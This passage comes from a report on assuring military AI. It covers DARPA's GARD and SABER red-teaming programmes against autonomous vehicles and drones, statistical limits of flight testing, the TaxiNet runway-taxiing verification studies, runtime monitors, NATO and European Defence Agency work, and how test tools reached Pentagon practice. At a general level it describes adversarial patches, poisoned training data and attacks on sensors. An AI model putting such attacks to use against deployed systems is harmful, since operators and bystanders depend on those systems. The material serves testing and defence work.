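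Randomised smoothing meets that description, under strict assumptions. The attacker's change has to be smaller than the certified radius, the drone has to use the majority vote whenever it labels a picture, and the user has to accept a small chance that the sample was misleading. The certificate doesn't cover poisoned training data. Researchers have designed separate certificates for patches, but these don't protect against every other kind of change.

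GARD aimed for protection against broad classes of attack, across several kinds of sensor and in the physical world. The published evidence does not guarantee protection on that scale. *SABER*, DARPA's official summary of the programme that followed, describes the security risks of AI on the battlefield as "largely unknown", which suggests that the agency did not think it had such a guarantee.

### From classifiers to vehicles in the field

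DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to train and equip a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack military AI systems in realistic conditions. DARPA issued the call for proposals in March 2025. The red team will attack autonomous ground vehicles and small helicopter-like drones that the armed forces could be using within three years.

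DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) gives a good reason to test attacks outside the laboratory. Most researchers who attack AI models completely control the input and often have full access to the model. On a battlefield, an attacker has to get that access first, and an adversarial patch has to work in glare, in bad weather and when the camera is moving. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate the danger.

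Yet Croce and Hein found that laboratory tests erred in the other direction, because weak attacks made defences look stronger than they were. Both errors can occur in the same experiment, and they don't necessarily cancel out. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, gives another reason why laboratory tests may miss dangers, which is that an enemy can also attack the sensors, data and communication links around a model.

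DARPA's SABER programme is due to last 24 months, with two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team will try to slow a ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it will try to make drones fail in their missions. Each exercise has four week-long experiments. The red team starts with existing tools to set a baseline, then adds tools the contractors have developed. It receives no passwords or copies of the models in advance. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) explains that the team will receive different amounts of information about the systems, so that DARPA can see how much difference access makes.

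GARD's scores rose when a defence improved, but SABER's rise when an attack improves:

score = 1 / (*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack as a share of its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, on scales from 0 to 1, and the three *θ*s are weights that DARPA can change to suit the situation. The score should be 40 per cent above the baseline by the end of each exercise.

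Suppose the weights are equal and the first attack slows the vehicle by a fifth, so that *P* is 0.8, while *T* and *C* are both 0.6. The score is 1.5. If the contractors then cut *T* and *C* to 0.31 each, the score rises to about 2.1 and meets the target, although the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. The score is a reasonable measure of risk, because an enemy can use a cheap, quick attack more often. But a report that attacks became "40 per cent more effective" may not mean that they did more damage.

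Three contractors had received awards by spring 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports contracts of $3.9 million for BAE Systems and $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin, both in February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract for work on attacks in the physical world. The three contracts total $12.6 million, which excludes the government red team and the vehicles.

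No results from the exercises seem to be public as of October 2026. The ground-vehicle exercise was due to start in June if the 24 months began with the first award in February, or in September if they began in May. In either case, the drone exercise would not begin until 2027.

### A common test and a common list

A shared test can reveal effects that a description of a method would not. GARD's researchers tested a defence that removes fine alterations from pictures and found that it made a program worse at finding objects in satellite pictures, both with and without an attack. Someone who had only read a description of the defence could reasonably have expected it to help. A test can also rank two defences in the same category, which IST-169's survey could not do.

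The NATO group's list is better for finding what a test has left out. Of the list's six conditions, GARD concentrated on adversarial action and explicitly excluded general noise. It had no separate test for rain on the lens, a shortage of tank pictures or a vehicle that fits none of the labels. The drone's classifier could recover all the accuracy lost to an attack and still be useless over snow. Running more of GARD's tests would not have revealed this because the problem was in the choice of tests, but a buyer with the NATO list could spot that problem in a few minutes.

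IST-169 distinguished between different users, and GARD's main score is most useful to one of them, the developer. SABER should be more useful to the people who approve and operate a system, because it measures whether the vehicle arrives and the mission succeeds. SABER also combines several of the NATO conditions, since the weather and light will change while the red team attacks.

Allies may not see SABER's findings. Unlike GARD, SABER requires each lead contractor to be an American organisation that can handle secret information. A NATO group could still copy the exercise design from the public call. It would need to borrow vehicles, a test range and a skilled red team for eight weeks of experiments, and its members would have to pay for this from their own budgets.

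## Assured autonomy and the verification of learning systems

An exercise like SABER's can show that a vehicle fails, but eight weeks without a failure would not prove that failures are rare. The officer who has to approve the drone needs a way to infer from a limited number of trials how reliable it will be over thousands of future flights.

### How many flights without a failure

Suppose every flight has the same probability of failure, *p*, and one flight has no effect on the next. The chance of *n* flights in a row without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The officer can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below *p* if, at a rate of *p*, a clean record that long would happen at most 5 per cent of the time:

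(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Flights needed without a failure | Time at ten flights a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 month |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 82 years |

If the drone fails once, the total number of flights needed to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 rises to about 4,700. Airliner designers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which would take about 340,000 years of continuous flying to show by testing alone.

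The calculation also holds only if the test flights resemble the real ones. Three thousand flights over dry summer roads provide very little evidence of how the system will perform over snow. Testers also cannot cover every condition, because even ten features of the surroundings with ten settings each make ten billion combinations. A working group of the US Department of Defense (2018) concluded that fully testing autonomous systems was "increasingly infeasible" as they became more independent.

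A learning system's clean record can also go out of date. If the drone's software retrains every week, last week's flights tested a different classifier. Its engineers would need evidence other than those flights to show that a small update could not have made it worse. At ten flights a day, each version would fly only 70 times, so counting flights could never support a claimed failure rate much below 1 in 23.

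### What Assured Autonomy paid for

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme looked for evidence that does not depend on counting trials. ExecutiveGov reported that Sandeep Neema, the programme manager at its launch in 2017, said using autonomous systems where safety was critical remained "challenging and controversial" despite the spread of uncrewed vehicles. Route Fifty's *Self-improvement for autonomous systems* (2017) described the hope that "continual assurance" would let confidence in a system grow after its release instead of being fixed at that point.

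In January 2020 DARPA still believed that safety guarantees lagged well behind the technology, because machine learning lacked the mathematics to support them. By May 2022 the programme had a new lead, William Martin, according to a notice from the Pentagon's office for operational testing.

Its teams worked on verification at design time, runtime monitors, and assurance cases that gain or lose support as new evidence arrives. Verification here means proving mathematically that a model of the system has some property for every input in a stated range, whereas a test checks one input at a time.

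SRI received about $2 million for its part. *Assured Learning*, by the software company Galois, describes another team's project to test and verify vehicles with learned controllers and to detect anomalies in their surroundings. Galois also complained that engineers had no framework for measuring assurance, so they could not easily tell how much a new proof or a better monitor added. On its tools portal, Assured Autonomy promised publicly available tools that commercial and military engineers could build into their own design software.

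### Proving that an aircraft stays on the runway

The best public illustration of such a proof concerns TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway by camera. It became a shared test case for researchers on verification, partly because its task is so simple. A camera on the right wing faces forward, and a neural network uses each picture to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how many degrees it points away from it. A formula then sets the steering:

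steering angle = −0.74*d* − 0.44*θ*

Here *d* is the distance from the centreline in metres and *θ* is the heading error in degrees. If the aircraft is 5 metres to the right of the centreline and is heading 10 degrees to the right, the formula gives −3.7 − 4.4 = −8.1, so the aircraft steers 8.1 degrees to the left. If the network wrongly estimates the distance as 3 metres, the aircraft steers only 6.6 degrees to the left.

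Unlike the formula, the network is hard to analyse. To prove that it never makes a dangerous mistake, researchers would have to consider every picture the camera could take from each position, but nobody can write down which patterns of pixels count as a view of the runway from 5 metres to the right.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gets round this by replacing the camera with a second neural network, a generator that produces pictures of the runway. The method has five steps:

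1. The researchers train the generator on pictures from a flight simulator. It takes the aircraft's distance and heading, plus two further numbers that represent everything else that might vary in the picture.
2. They join the generator to TaxiNet's network. The combined network turns four numbers into a steering angle, so there are no longer any pixels to describe.
3. They divide the possible distances and headings into a grid of 128 by 128 cells.
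4. For each cell, a verification tool finds limits on the steering angle that hold for every position in the cell and every picture the generator can make there.
5. From those limits they work out every cell that the aircraft could reach next. They repeat this until the set of reachable cells stops growing.

If the grid covers 10 metres and 10 degrees on either side, each cell is about 16 centimetres wide and spans 0.16 degrees. In the cell around 5 metres and 10 degrees, perfect estimates would always produce a steering angle close to 8.1 degrees. The tool might show that the network's mistakes widen this to a range of 6 to 9 degrees. The aircraft could therefore end up with several different headings, all of which the researchers have to follow. At 5 metres a second, it also drifts almost 0.9 metres further to the right in the first second before its heading changes much.

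The researchers checked that the aircraft would never leave the runway, and that it would move towards the centre and stay there. They proved the first property for any starting distance within the runway's edges, as long as the aircraft pointed roughly straight ahead. The proof failed mainly when the aircraft started near an edge and pointed outwards, where it probably had no time to turn. For the second property, the set of reachable cells shrank within 16 seconds to a small region near the centreline and stayed there.

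The limits on steering are deliberately cautious, so the analysis counts some cells as reachable that the aircraft could never enter. A verdict of "safe" is therefore reliable within the model, but the result for a cell without that verdict is inconclusive. If Boeing retrained the network, the researchers could rerun the proof on a computer, whereas the 3/*p* calculation would require a new series of drives.

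### What the proof left out

According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), the researchers had to simplify the generator, which imitates the camera, before they could analyse it. They replaced it with a more compact network that imitated its pictures, and also used a smaller network for the controller. The proof therefore applies to the compact network's pictures. If real pictures contain something that this network never produces, such as a puddle that reflects the sky, the proof doesn't cover it.

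The original method also simplified time by moving the aircraft forward in steps, so the aircraft could in principle leave the runway and return between two checks. The 2024 paper addressed this by verifying the same system in continuous time.

The original method was too cautious because it combined any steering angle within a cell's limits with any position in that cell, including impossible combinations. Another follow-up, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), addressed this by analysing the network and the aircraft's motion together, so that each position kept its own steering angle. It also tried analysing two steps at a time, because the impossible cells from one step otherwise become starting points for the next.

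Researchers were still working on the gap between generated and real pictures in September 2026. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) checks a generator against real pictures that it never saw in training, by comparing the distances that the vehicle's network estimates from the generated and real versions. This measure is sensible because a generated picture can look wrong to a person and still have the same effect on the steering as a real one. The paper describes a second test case, in which a car brakes for an obstacle, as still open. One neural network estimates the distance to the obstacle, and another sets the brakes 20 times a second. The second network may be part of the difficulty, since TaxiNet steers by an explicit formula instead.

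### Three studies and three requirements

Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, a stricter requirement than the one in the proof. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), a team from Berkeley tested TaxiNet against Boeing's requirement in a flight simulator. The team used its VerifAI software to choose the starting conditions and ran each test for 30 seconds.

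Boeing did not at first tell the Berkeley team which pictures it had used to train the network, just as a ministry might buy a classifier without knowing how it was trained. Boeing disclosed the details after the first round of experiments, and the team then trained its own version and repeated the experiments. The team also retrained the network with the same amount of data and the same settings, so that any change in its driving would come from the choice of pictures.

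A third approach estimates how often the system fails. *SAVER* (2024), which presents a set of tools for this, started the aircraft 5 metres off the centreline with a heading error of 10 degrees and added random noise to every pixel. The aircraft had 100 metres, or 20 seconds, to get within 1 metre of the centreline. The number of simulated runs comes from a standard formula:

*n* ≥ ln(2/*β*) / (2*ε*²)

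Here *ε* is the largest acceptable error in the estimated probability and *β* is the chance that the error exceeds this. With *ε* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.001, the formula gives 381 runs. The aircraft failed the test because its probability of getting within 1 metre was below 90 per cent.

So few runs are enough only because the estimate is rough. An error of 0.1 is acceptable for checking whether the system works nine times in ten, but useless for measuring a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Reducing *ε* to 0.001 would raise the number of runs to 3.8 million.

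| Study | Requirement | Pictures | What a good result would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Formal Analysis and Redesign* | Within 1.5 m of the centreline | Flight simulator | That the search found no failures |
| *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers* | Stays on the runway and moves to the centre | Generator | That failure is impossible within the model |
| *SAVER* | Within 1 m of the centreline after 100 m, at least 90% of the time | With added noise | That failures are rarer than a stated rate in those conditions |

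The failure under noise does not contradict the proof, because the noise produced images that the generator was not built to make, and an aircraft can miss the 1-metre target without leaving the runway. But anyone told only that researchers had "verified TaxiNet" would not know which of these requirements it had met.

### Watching for unfamiliar pictures

A runtime monitor can help with the proof's weakest assumption by checking whether each picture resembles those the designers had in mind. Slides by Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe monitors that researchers at Vanderbilt University developed and evaluated on a set of airport pictures, driving data and an underwater vehicle.

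One version uses an autoencoder, a network that squeezes a picture into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. The network practises on normal pictures, so it tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The size of the error becomes a score for strangeness, and the monitor compares it with the scores of normal pictures that the researchers set aside earlier:

*P* = (number of normal pictures with a score at least as high + 1) / (number of normal pictures + 1)

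If the researchers set aside 999 normal pictures and only 4 of them score at least as high as the new one, *P* is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A new picture taken under the same conditions as the others would produce a value that low no more than once in 200 times on average.

This method, conformal prediction, is attractive because a poor autoencoder doesn't increase the rate of false alarms, although it misses more of the unfamiliar pictures. An aircraft that checks one picture a second would still have about 18 false alarms an hour at that threshold. Koutsoukos's slides therefore also cover novelty in a series of measurements, where several unfamiliar pictures in a row are stronger evidence than a single one.

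When the alarm sounds, the aircraft can brake, but the drone has no such easy option in the air. It could pass the image to a human or fly home, though it would have to do either without relying on the classifier now in doubt.

A monitor also cannot tell whether the network has made a mistake. It might reject a strange picture that TaxiNet reads perfectly well, or accept a familiar one that TaxiNet misreads. The proof is supposed to cover the familiar pictures, which is why an assurance case needs both. For TaxiNet, the case might rest on four claims:

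- The aircraft stays on the runway if the camera's pictures are like the generator's.
- The pictures usually are like the generator's.
- The monitor notices when they are not.
- The aircraft can then stop before it reaches the edge.

If the airport installs new lights, the second claim loses its support, but the proof of the first still holds. Engineers would have to collect pictures under the new lights and perhaps retrain the generator, but they would not have to rebuild the whole argument. In practice, continual assurance means this kind of partial update, which is less ambitious than the term suggests because the network in the proof did not learn while the aircraft was moving.

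### Symbolic reasoning and guarantees about capability

DARPA has since started two programmes that take other approaches to the problem. Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), for which it sought proposals in 2022, combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules and logic. DARPA claims that such hybrids will be more robust and easier to assure than neural networks alone.

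TaxiNet shows the appeal of this approach, because nearly all the trouble came from the network rather than the steering formula. If a drone relied more on rules, proof tools would have less of the network to verify. A rule might forbid labelling the same vehicle as a tank in one picture and a school bus in the next. But the rules apply only to the network's output. If the network mistakes muddy ruts for tracks in every picture, its output will be consistent and such a rule will not detect the error.

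Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), which followed in 2024, seeks mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can and cannot do. Buyers want to know how a system will perform on questions that were not in the test. The 3/*p* calculation extends test results to new questions only if they come from the same source as the old ones. DARPA hopes that better mathematics can support predictions about whole classes of problems.

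AIQ addresses the difficulty of specifying the tasks a system will face, which is a minor problem for TaxiNet. A designer can divide an aircraft's possible positions on a runway into cells, but nobody has a comparable grid for the reports that a language model might have to summarise. A guarantee about such a model would first need a precise description of the tasks it covers, so the most useful test of AIQ's claim would be to predict a system's failure rate on a new class of tasks and then measure it.

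### NATO's work on testing vehicles

NATO's groups have approached assurance from the perspective of the people who run trials and approve equipment. Their work is spread over several panels of the NATO Science and Technology Organization (STO). The table lists the activities closest to verification, testing and certification in the STO's 2021 and 2024 programmes and in the Czech list of autumn 2024.

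| Panel | Activity | Form | Start or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | AVT-341, assessing the mobility of autonomous ground vehicles | Task group | 2021 |
| Vehicles | AVT-407, qualification and certification by analysis | Workshop | 2024 |
| Vehicles | AVT-408, a demonstration of mobility assessment | Task group | 2024 |
| Systems | SCI-335, autonomy from a system perspective | Specialists' meeting | May 2021 |
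| Systems | SCI-338, flight testing of uncrewed aircraft | Reference volume | Listed in 2021 |
| Systems | SCI-328, flight testing of uncrewed aircraft | Symposium | 2022 |
| Systems | SCI-369, trust in the development, testing and operation of autonomous and AI systems | Task group | January 2025 |
| Information | IST-210, AI security and assurance | Symposium | 2024 |
| Information | IST-215, AI assurance and security | Task group | 2024 |

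Five of the nine are meetings or reference works, which suits a field where testers need to learn from each other. SCI-338, for example, was to become volume 37 in a series of handbooks on flight testing. Such a handbook can stop a small country from repeating a mistake that another country's test pilots made years ago, although it proves nothing about any particular drone.

The vehicles panel has gone furthest towards a common method. Jayakumar, of the US Army's centre for ground vehicles, presented the work of AVT-341 in *Off-Road Mobility Assessment Methods and Tools for Autonomous Military Ground Systems*. He warned that autonomous vehicles were still poorly understood amid the race to field them.

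Assessing mobility means working out whether a vehicle can cross a piece of ground, and how fast. For a vehicle with a driver, that depends mainly on the engine, the wheels and the soil. An autonomous vehicle also has to recognise that it can cross. It might have enough power to drive through tall grass but stop because its sensors register the grass as a wall. A model that accounts only for engines and soil would predict that the vehicle gets through.

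The panel already had a mobility model, developed by the 53-member team whose costs appeared earlier. In the 2021 programme, one task group (AVT-308) demonstrated the new model and another (AVT-327) prepared a standardisation recommendation, NATO's formal advice to its members to use a common method. In 2024 the panel planned a further demonstration that would combine the model with autonomous driving aids, according to NATO STO.

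This is the strongest evidence for research by agreement. Allies shared a method, tried it together and began to turn it into a standard. IST-169 did none of this for robustness. The work may have been easier because a vehicle's performance on a slope is a familiar physical quantity. Agreeing on what a camera can recognise is likely to be harder.

*Modelling and Simulation Tools for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Systems* (Maguer, Tremori and Been, 2019), from NATO's maritime centre, distinguishes verification, which is checking that a system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking that it is fit for its purpose. The TaxiNet proof is verification. If the specification requires only that the aircraft stay on the runway, a system that weaves from side to side could meet it and still be unfit to use.

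The newer groups have had little time to report. SCI-369 can run until January 2028 under the STO's three-year rule, and IST-215 until 2027. No report from SCI-369 seems to be public. According to its full title, the group aims to speed up trust as well as establish it, which is risky if armed forces come to trust a system before they have evidence that it is trustworthy.

### The European Defence Agency's list

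The European Defence Agency, which helps European Union members work together on military equipment, provides a second example of what multinational agreement alone can achieve. A working group there published *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a list of properties that trustworthy military AI should have. Each entry has a definition, and many also cite an existing standard or paper and suggest a way of measuring the property.

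The list provides a common set of definitions, which the STO lacked when Granak and colleagues complained about its inconsistent terms. It sensibly takes several definitions from international standards, one from a draft aviation standard, and that of "governability" from NATO's principles of responsible use. If NATO's groups adopted the same definitions, "reliability" could at least have the same meaning in a report from Brussels as in one from an STO task group.

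Its entry on reliability is one of the most useful. It covers how a system performs on data like its training data and on data that differ slightly, whether the system can recognise data that are very different, whether its stated confidence is accurate, and whether it withstands deliberate attacks. A ministry could turn these questions into tests. The entry on representative data calls for a function that gives a high probability to familiar data and a low one to unfamiliar data, which is close to the runtime monitor described earlier.

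The working group's treatment of robustness is weaker. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which no system has and no test could show. It suggests measuring delays, errors and deviations under introduced faults and simulated attacks, but sets no perturbation limit or minimum set of attacks. Several of the other metrics are based on web pages by software companies and individual testers, which are weak support for a military requirement.

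The biggest gap is in the part on safety, where none of the five entries (self-protection, autonomy, levels of autonomy for weapons, certification and sovereignty) has a metric. The document defines certification as the process that a system must go through before its release, but the definition refers to no standard for that process. The document also records no agreement among the experts on what evidence certification should require.

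### Better proofs or agreement about evidence

Researchers on one side of the resulting dispute think assurance has to wait for better proofs. A committee can agree that a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 should be testable, but testing it in practice requires a method that needs fewer than 300,000 flights, and such methods are still immature for systems with cameras. Verifying the braking car is still an open research problem, and the car is far simpler than a drone over a battlefield. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024), a roadmap by a group within an international engineering society, likewise argues that autonomous systems strain existing verification methods and sets out research to fill the gaps.

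Others can reply that a proof always depends on assumptions, and that an authority has to decide which to accept. More mathematics would tighten the limits on TaxiNet's steering, but it would not settle how closely the generator's pictures must match the camera's, how many unfamiliar pictures the monitor may miss, or whether the aircraft should stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline or merely on the runway. Until an authority sets these requirements, researchers will choose their own, as in three studies of the same aircraft that each used a different one.

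Both arguments are right about different parts of the TaxiNet case. The proof that the aircraft stays on the runway already exists, and the main obstacle to using it is the lack of an agreed standard for its assumptions. For the braking car, there is not yet a proof to which an authority could apply such a standard. Agreeing on standards would still help, because a team that knows it is allowed to miss one unfamiliar picture in a hundred has a definite target and may find that a rougher method is good enough.

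*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) proposes approving systems through licences supported by evidence, which would reduce how much has to be proved at once. The Norwegian drone might first receive a licence to label vehicles on dry roads in daylight, with a human checking its labels over snow. Those supervised flights would then count as evidence for a wider licence. The US Department of Defense's guidebook for testing autonomous systems (2025) includes a similar idea, certification for particular tasks, along with assurance cases and runtime monitoring.

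A narrow licence makes the evidence easier to gather, because the test flights have to represent fewer conditions. It doesn't reduce the number of flights needed. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 on dry roads would still take 3,000 flights without a failure, or a good substitute for them. DARPA's results are most useful as such substitutes. NATO's groups are better placed to write the terms of the licence, because their members come from the countries that would have to accept it.

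## What reached practice, and how soon

A sound proof or a fair test helps a drone's operators only once somebody who builds, tests or buys drones uses it. The influence of research can range from a passing mention in a paper to deciding a purchase, so the evidence should be graded on a scale.

### Six levels of influence

| Level | What happens | Example: the Norwegian engineer's snow test |
|---|---|---|
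| 1. Citation | Other researchers refer to the work | A Canadian paper mentions her report |
| 2. Download | People obtain a copy | Testers in Estonia fetch her software |
| 3. Upkeep | Somebody keeps it working after the original funding ends | Another laboratory updates it for new cameras |
| 4. Guidance | A test procedure or standard names it | A handbook recommends the snow test |
| 5. Requirement | Buyers have to use it | Norway won't buy a classifier without a snow score |
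| 6. Decision | Somebody acts differently because of it | Norway rejects a classifier that failed |

Research can skip levels. If Canadian officers hear the engineer's results at a meeting and drop a bad supplier, her work has reached level 6 without a citation or a download, and people outside the meeting may never know. Downloads are counted automatically, but ministries seldom explain why they rejected a product. Public evidence is therefore plentiful for the lower levels and scarce for the higher ones, which makes DARPA's software look more influential than a task group's advice.

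### From GARD to the Pentagon's test software

In March 2024, Turek said that DARPA had given some of GARD's tools to the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon had formed in 2022 to speed up its use of AI. According to DefenseScoop, he considered the CDAO a natural partner because it could spread the tools across the department. He also called GARD's defences state-of-the-art, which is DARPA's judgement of its own programme.

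CDAO's documents support the claim about the handover. A set of slides from the month before, *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), lists Armory, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and an explainable-AI toolkit among CDAO's testing tools. CDAO was assembling them in a programme for common test software, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). It had planned this by August 2022, when its *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) described a set of compatible tools for many kinds of model. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* says a common set was needed because Pentagon programmes were developing their own test tools, with little guarantee that these would work together.

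Two Six Technologies, which built Armory for GARD, began work on a JATIC version in 2023. The company copied the original code and then changed it radically, according to its *Armory open-source strategy*. It kept the new version on a closed server while CDAO decided how JATIC should handle open-source software, and planned to release it publicly as Armory's successor by the end of 2023.

The successor is easier to build into other software but seems to cover less. According to its Ecosyste.ms catalogue entry, *armory-library*, it specialises in attacks on a finished model's inputs and leaves poisoned training data to future releases. GARD had covered both. A tester who relied on the new version alone could miss sabotaged training data, such as pictures in which tanks have been marked with yellow paint.

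JATIC also offers some of the Toolbox's methods under the name HEART. JATIC's *Introduction to HEART* describes user guides and a version for people who write little code.

The explainable-AI toolkit, which produces saliency maps, came out of DARPA's XAI programme and a separate one-year project to build a first version. Four Kitware researchers presented its main package to other scientists (Hu, Tunison and colleagues, in *Xaitk-Saliency*). Kitware also supplies JATIC with software that simulates realistic disturbances to a particular sensor. It wants to combine this software with the toolkit so that a saliency map can help explain why a model failed. This would fill a gap in GARD, which excluded ordinary noise. But the disturbance software came from research with another body, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

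The best-documented part of the handover is the software for testing defences, although Turek spoke of the defences themselves. None of these accounts mentions a vehicle or weapon that now runs a GARD defence. The testing software may be more useful than the defences, because testers can add new attacks to it, whereas a defence loses value when somebody finds a way round it.

All of these accounts also come from DARPA, the office that received the tools, or companies that CDAO pays to develop them. A tester's report that Armory had found a fault in a particular system would be much stronger evidence, but none seems to be public. *IBM Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, invited users to submit examples of use but had none. This is weak evidence about armed forces, because few military testers would think of writing to the OECD.

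### Who looks after the tools now

GARD's plan depended on developers continuing to write new defences. In an interview for the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*, Draper, GARD's manager, said he did not expect any defence to work forever. He hoped that when a new attack appeared, a community of developers would write a defence and quickly distribute it through the Toolbox. He intended the Toolbox for people who build AI systems and Armory for people who test them.

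Work on the original Armory has stopped. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed* lists the last change as 19 January 2024, and a notice on Armory's download page, PyPI's *armory-testbed*, directs everyone outside GARD to the successor.

The successor has slowed down too. Two Six promised the other JATIC teams quarterly releases. piwheels' *armory-library* page lists twelve releases between August 2023 and June 2024, then none up to October 2025. Programmers seem to have kept changing the code until about mid-2025, but only three contributed in the last year counted, compared with 35 over the project's history. Two Six may have considered the software finished, or JATIC's money may have run out.

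The Toolbox is downloaded far more often than Armory's successor. pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page lists 27,716 downloads in 30 days and 1.9 million in total as of June 2026, while Ecosyste.ms lists 61 in a month for the successor. The gap is hard to interpret because the Toolbox's figure includes automated systems that download it again whenever they rebuild a program, and installing Armory normally downloads the Toolbox too. Some of JATIC's users may also get Armory from the programme's own server, whose downloads public counters miss.

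JATIC lists a Linux Foundation body as the Toolbox's maintainer, while IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* describes IBM's team as leading its development. Both can be right, because a foundation can host a project while a company pays the programmers. If IBM stopped supporting the work, the Toolbox would still have a host but might have no developers.

According to Debian's *CVE-2026-31229*, one part of the Toolbox loads model files unsafely, so an attacker who supplies the file can run programs on the tester's computer. A ministry that tests a seller's classifier may be loading such a file. Many users will never encounter the flaw because it is in a component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs. But it affects every version up to 1.20.1, which was released in July 2025 and was still the latest in June 2026.

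Kitware still maintains the explainable-AI toolkit. CDAO gave the company $2.2 million for a second year of work on the toolkit and the disturbance software. A related package of examples for JATIC was updated in January 2026, according to Anaconda's *xaitk-jatic* page. The page shows 67,300 total downloads but none in the past six months, which is another reason to be wary of download counts.

### From a list of tools to a requirement

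A document's type determines whether it is binding. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025) distinguishes the Pentagon's instructions and manuals, which set requirements, from its guidebooks, which add detail.

The most relevant guidebook is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). Its list of acronyms includes JATIC but not DARPA, GARD or NATO, and its references include a CDAO guide on JATIC's website. A tester could therefore find JATIC through the guidebook without learning where some of JATIC's tools came from.

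A page from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, points researchers to Armory and the Toolbox, and an online self-assessment guide from CDAO still listed JATIC as a resource in July 2026. These mentions put the tools at the bottom of level 4.

A document like the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) could take them to level 5. The manual, in force since 9 December 2024, assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. But neither Two Six nor Kitware mentions a rule requiring programmes to use its tools, though both companies would have good reason to advertise one.

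Testers who want to use the tools may also lack access to the model. Many of the strongest attacks are white-box attacks, which are impossible if the seller provides only the model's output labels. The February 2025 guidebook advises testers to make sure that contracts give them access to models and training data, and warns that companies may be reluctant to share their synthetic training data. In a 2021 paper, IST-169 had worried about buyers who could not check how a seller trained a system. The guidebook may draw on that paper, but anyone who buys commercial AI would soon discover the same problem.

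### Where NATO's findings went

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in October 2021, with explainability and reliability among its principles of responsible use. A year later the allies' defence ministers set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, whose first job was to develop a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO revised the strategy in July 2024 and gave more attention to testing. A task group's findings could be expected to appear in both versions of the strategy and in the board's work.

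It is unclear whether the STO's research shaped NATO's first AI strategy, published in 2021. Granak and colleagues published their review of that research ten months after the strategy. They introduce the review as a way to share findings with the rest of NATO, and say the strategy sped up the adoption of AI, but do not claim that the STO's research shaped it. The STO had found that AI in human-machine teams should be explainable, and the strategy also includes explainability. But by 2021 DARPA had spent four years on explainable AI and the idea was widespread, so its inclusion in the strategy does not show that it came from the STO.

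The STO's access rules also hide much of what its groups achieve. A reader needs an STO account to open most of the reports in the review, and for the more restricted ones the website gives only basic details such as the title. A Norwegian test manual could follow a task group's advice closely without being able to quote it publicly.

In its *2024 NATO STO Highlights*, the NATO Science & Technology Organization (STO) reports some uptake. It says that a task group on planning the use of many sensors together (SAS-158) provided input for a standard, and that another group (IST-192) tried out ANTICIPE, a prototype that gathers and processes the information a commander needs. The STO describes ANTICIPE as the first AI tool for assisted decision-making to be tested in an Article 5 exercise, in which NATO practises defending a member from attack.

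IST-192 studied the operators' trust, workload and situational awareness during the exercise. This study was closer to practice than a laboratory benchmark because the users were doing something like their real work. The STO concludes that such a tool can speed up decisions, but its summary gives no measurements and names no headquarters that adopted the prototype.

| Output | Highest level with public evidence | Basis |
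|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 4, weakly | Official lists name it; IBM still leads its development |
| Armory | 4, weakly | Official lists name it; JATIC paid for a successor |
| XAI toolkit | 4, weakly | CDAO lists it and pays for its upkeep |
| NATO's vehicle mobility model | 4 | A task group prepared a standardisation recommendation |
| SAS-158 on sensor planning | Possibly 4 | The STO reports input to a standard |
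| ANTICIPE | Off the scale | A trial in an exercise, with no reported adoption |
| IST-169's robustness survey | None confirmed | It won a prize at a NATO symposium |

The mobility model has the clearest route to level 5, but it is only partly an example of research on trustworthy AI.

### How long it took

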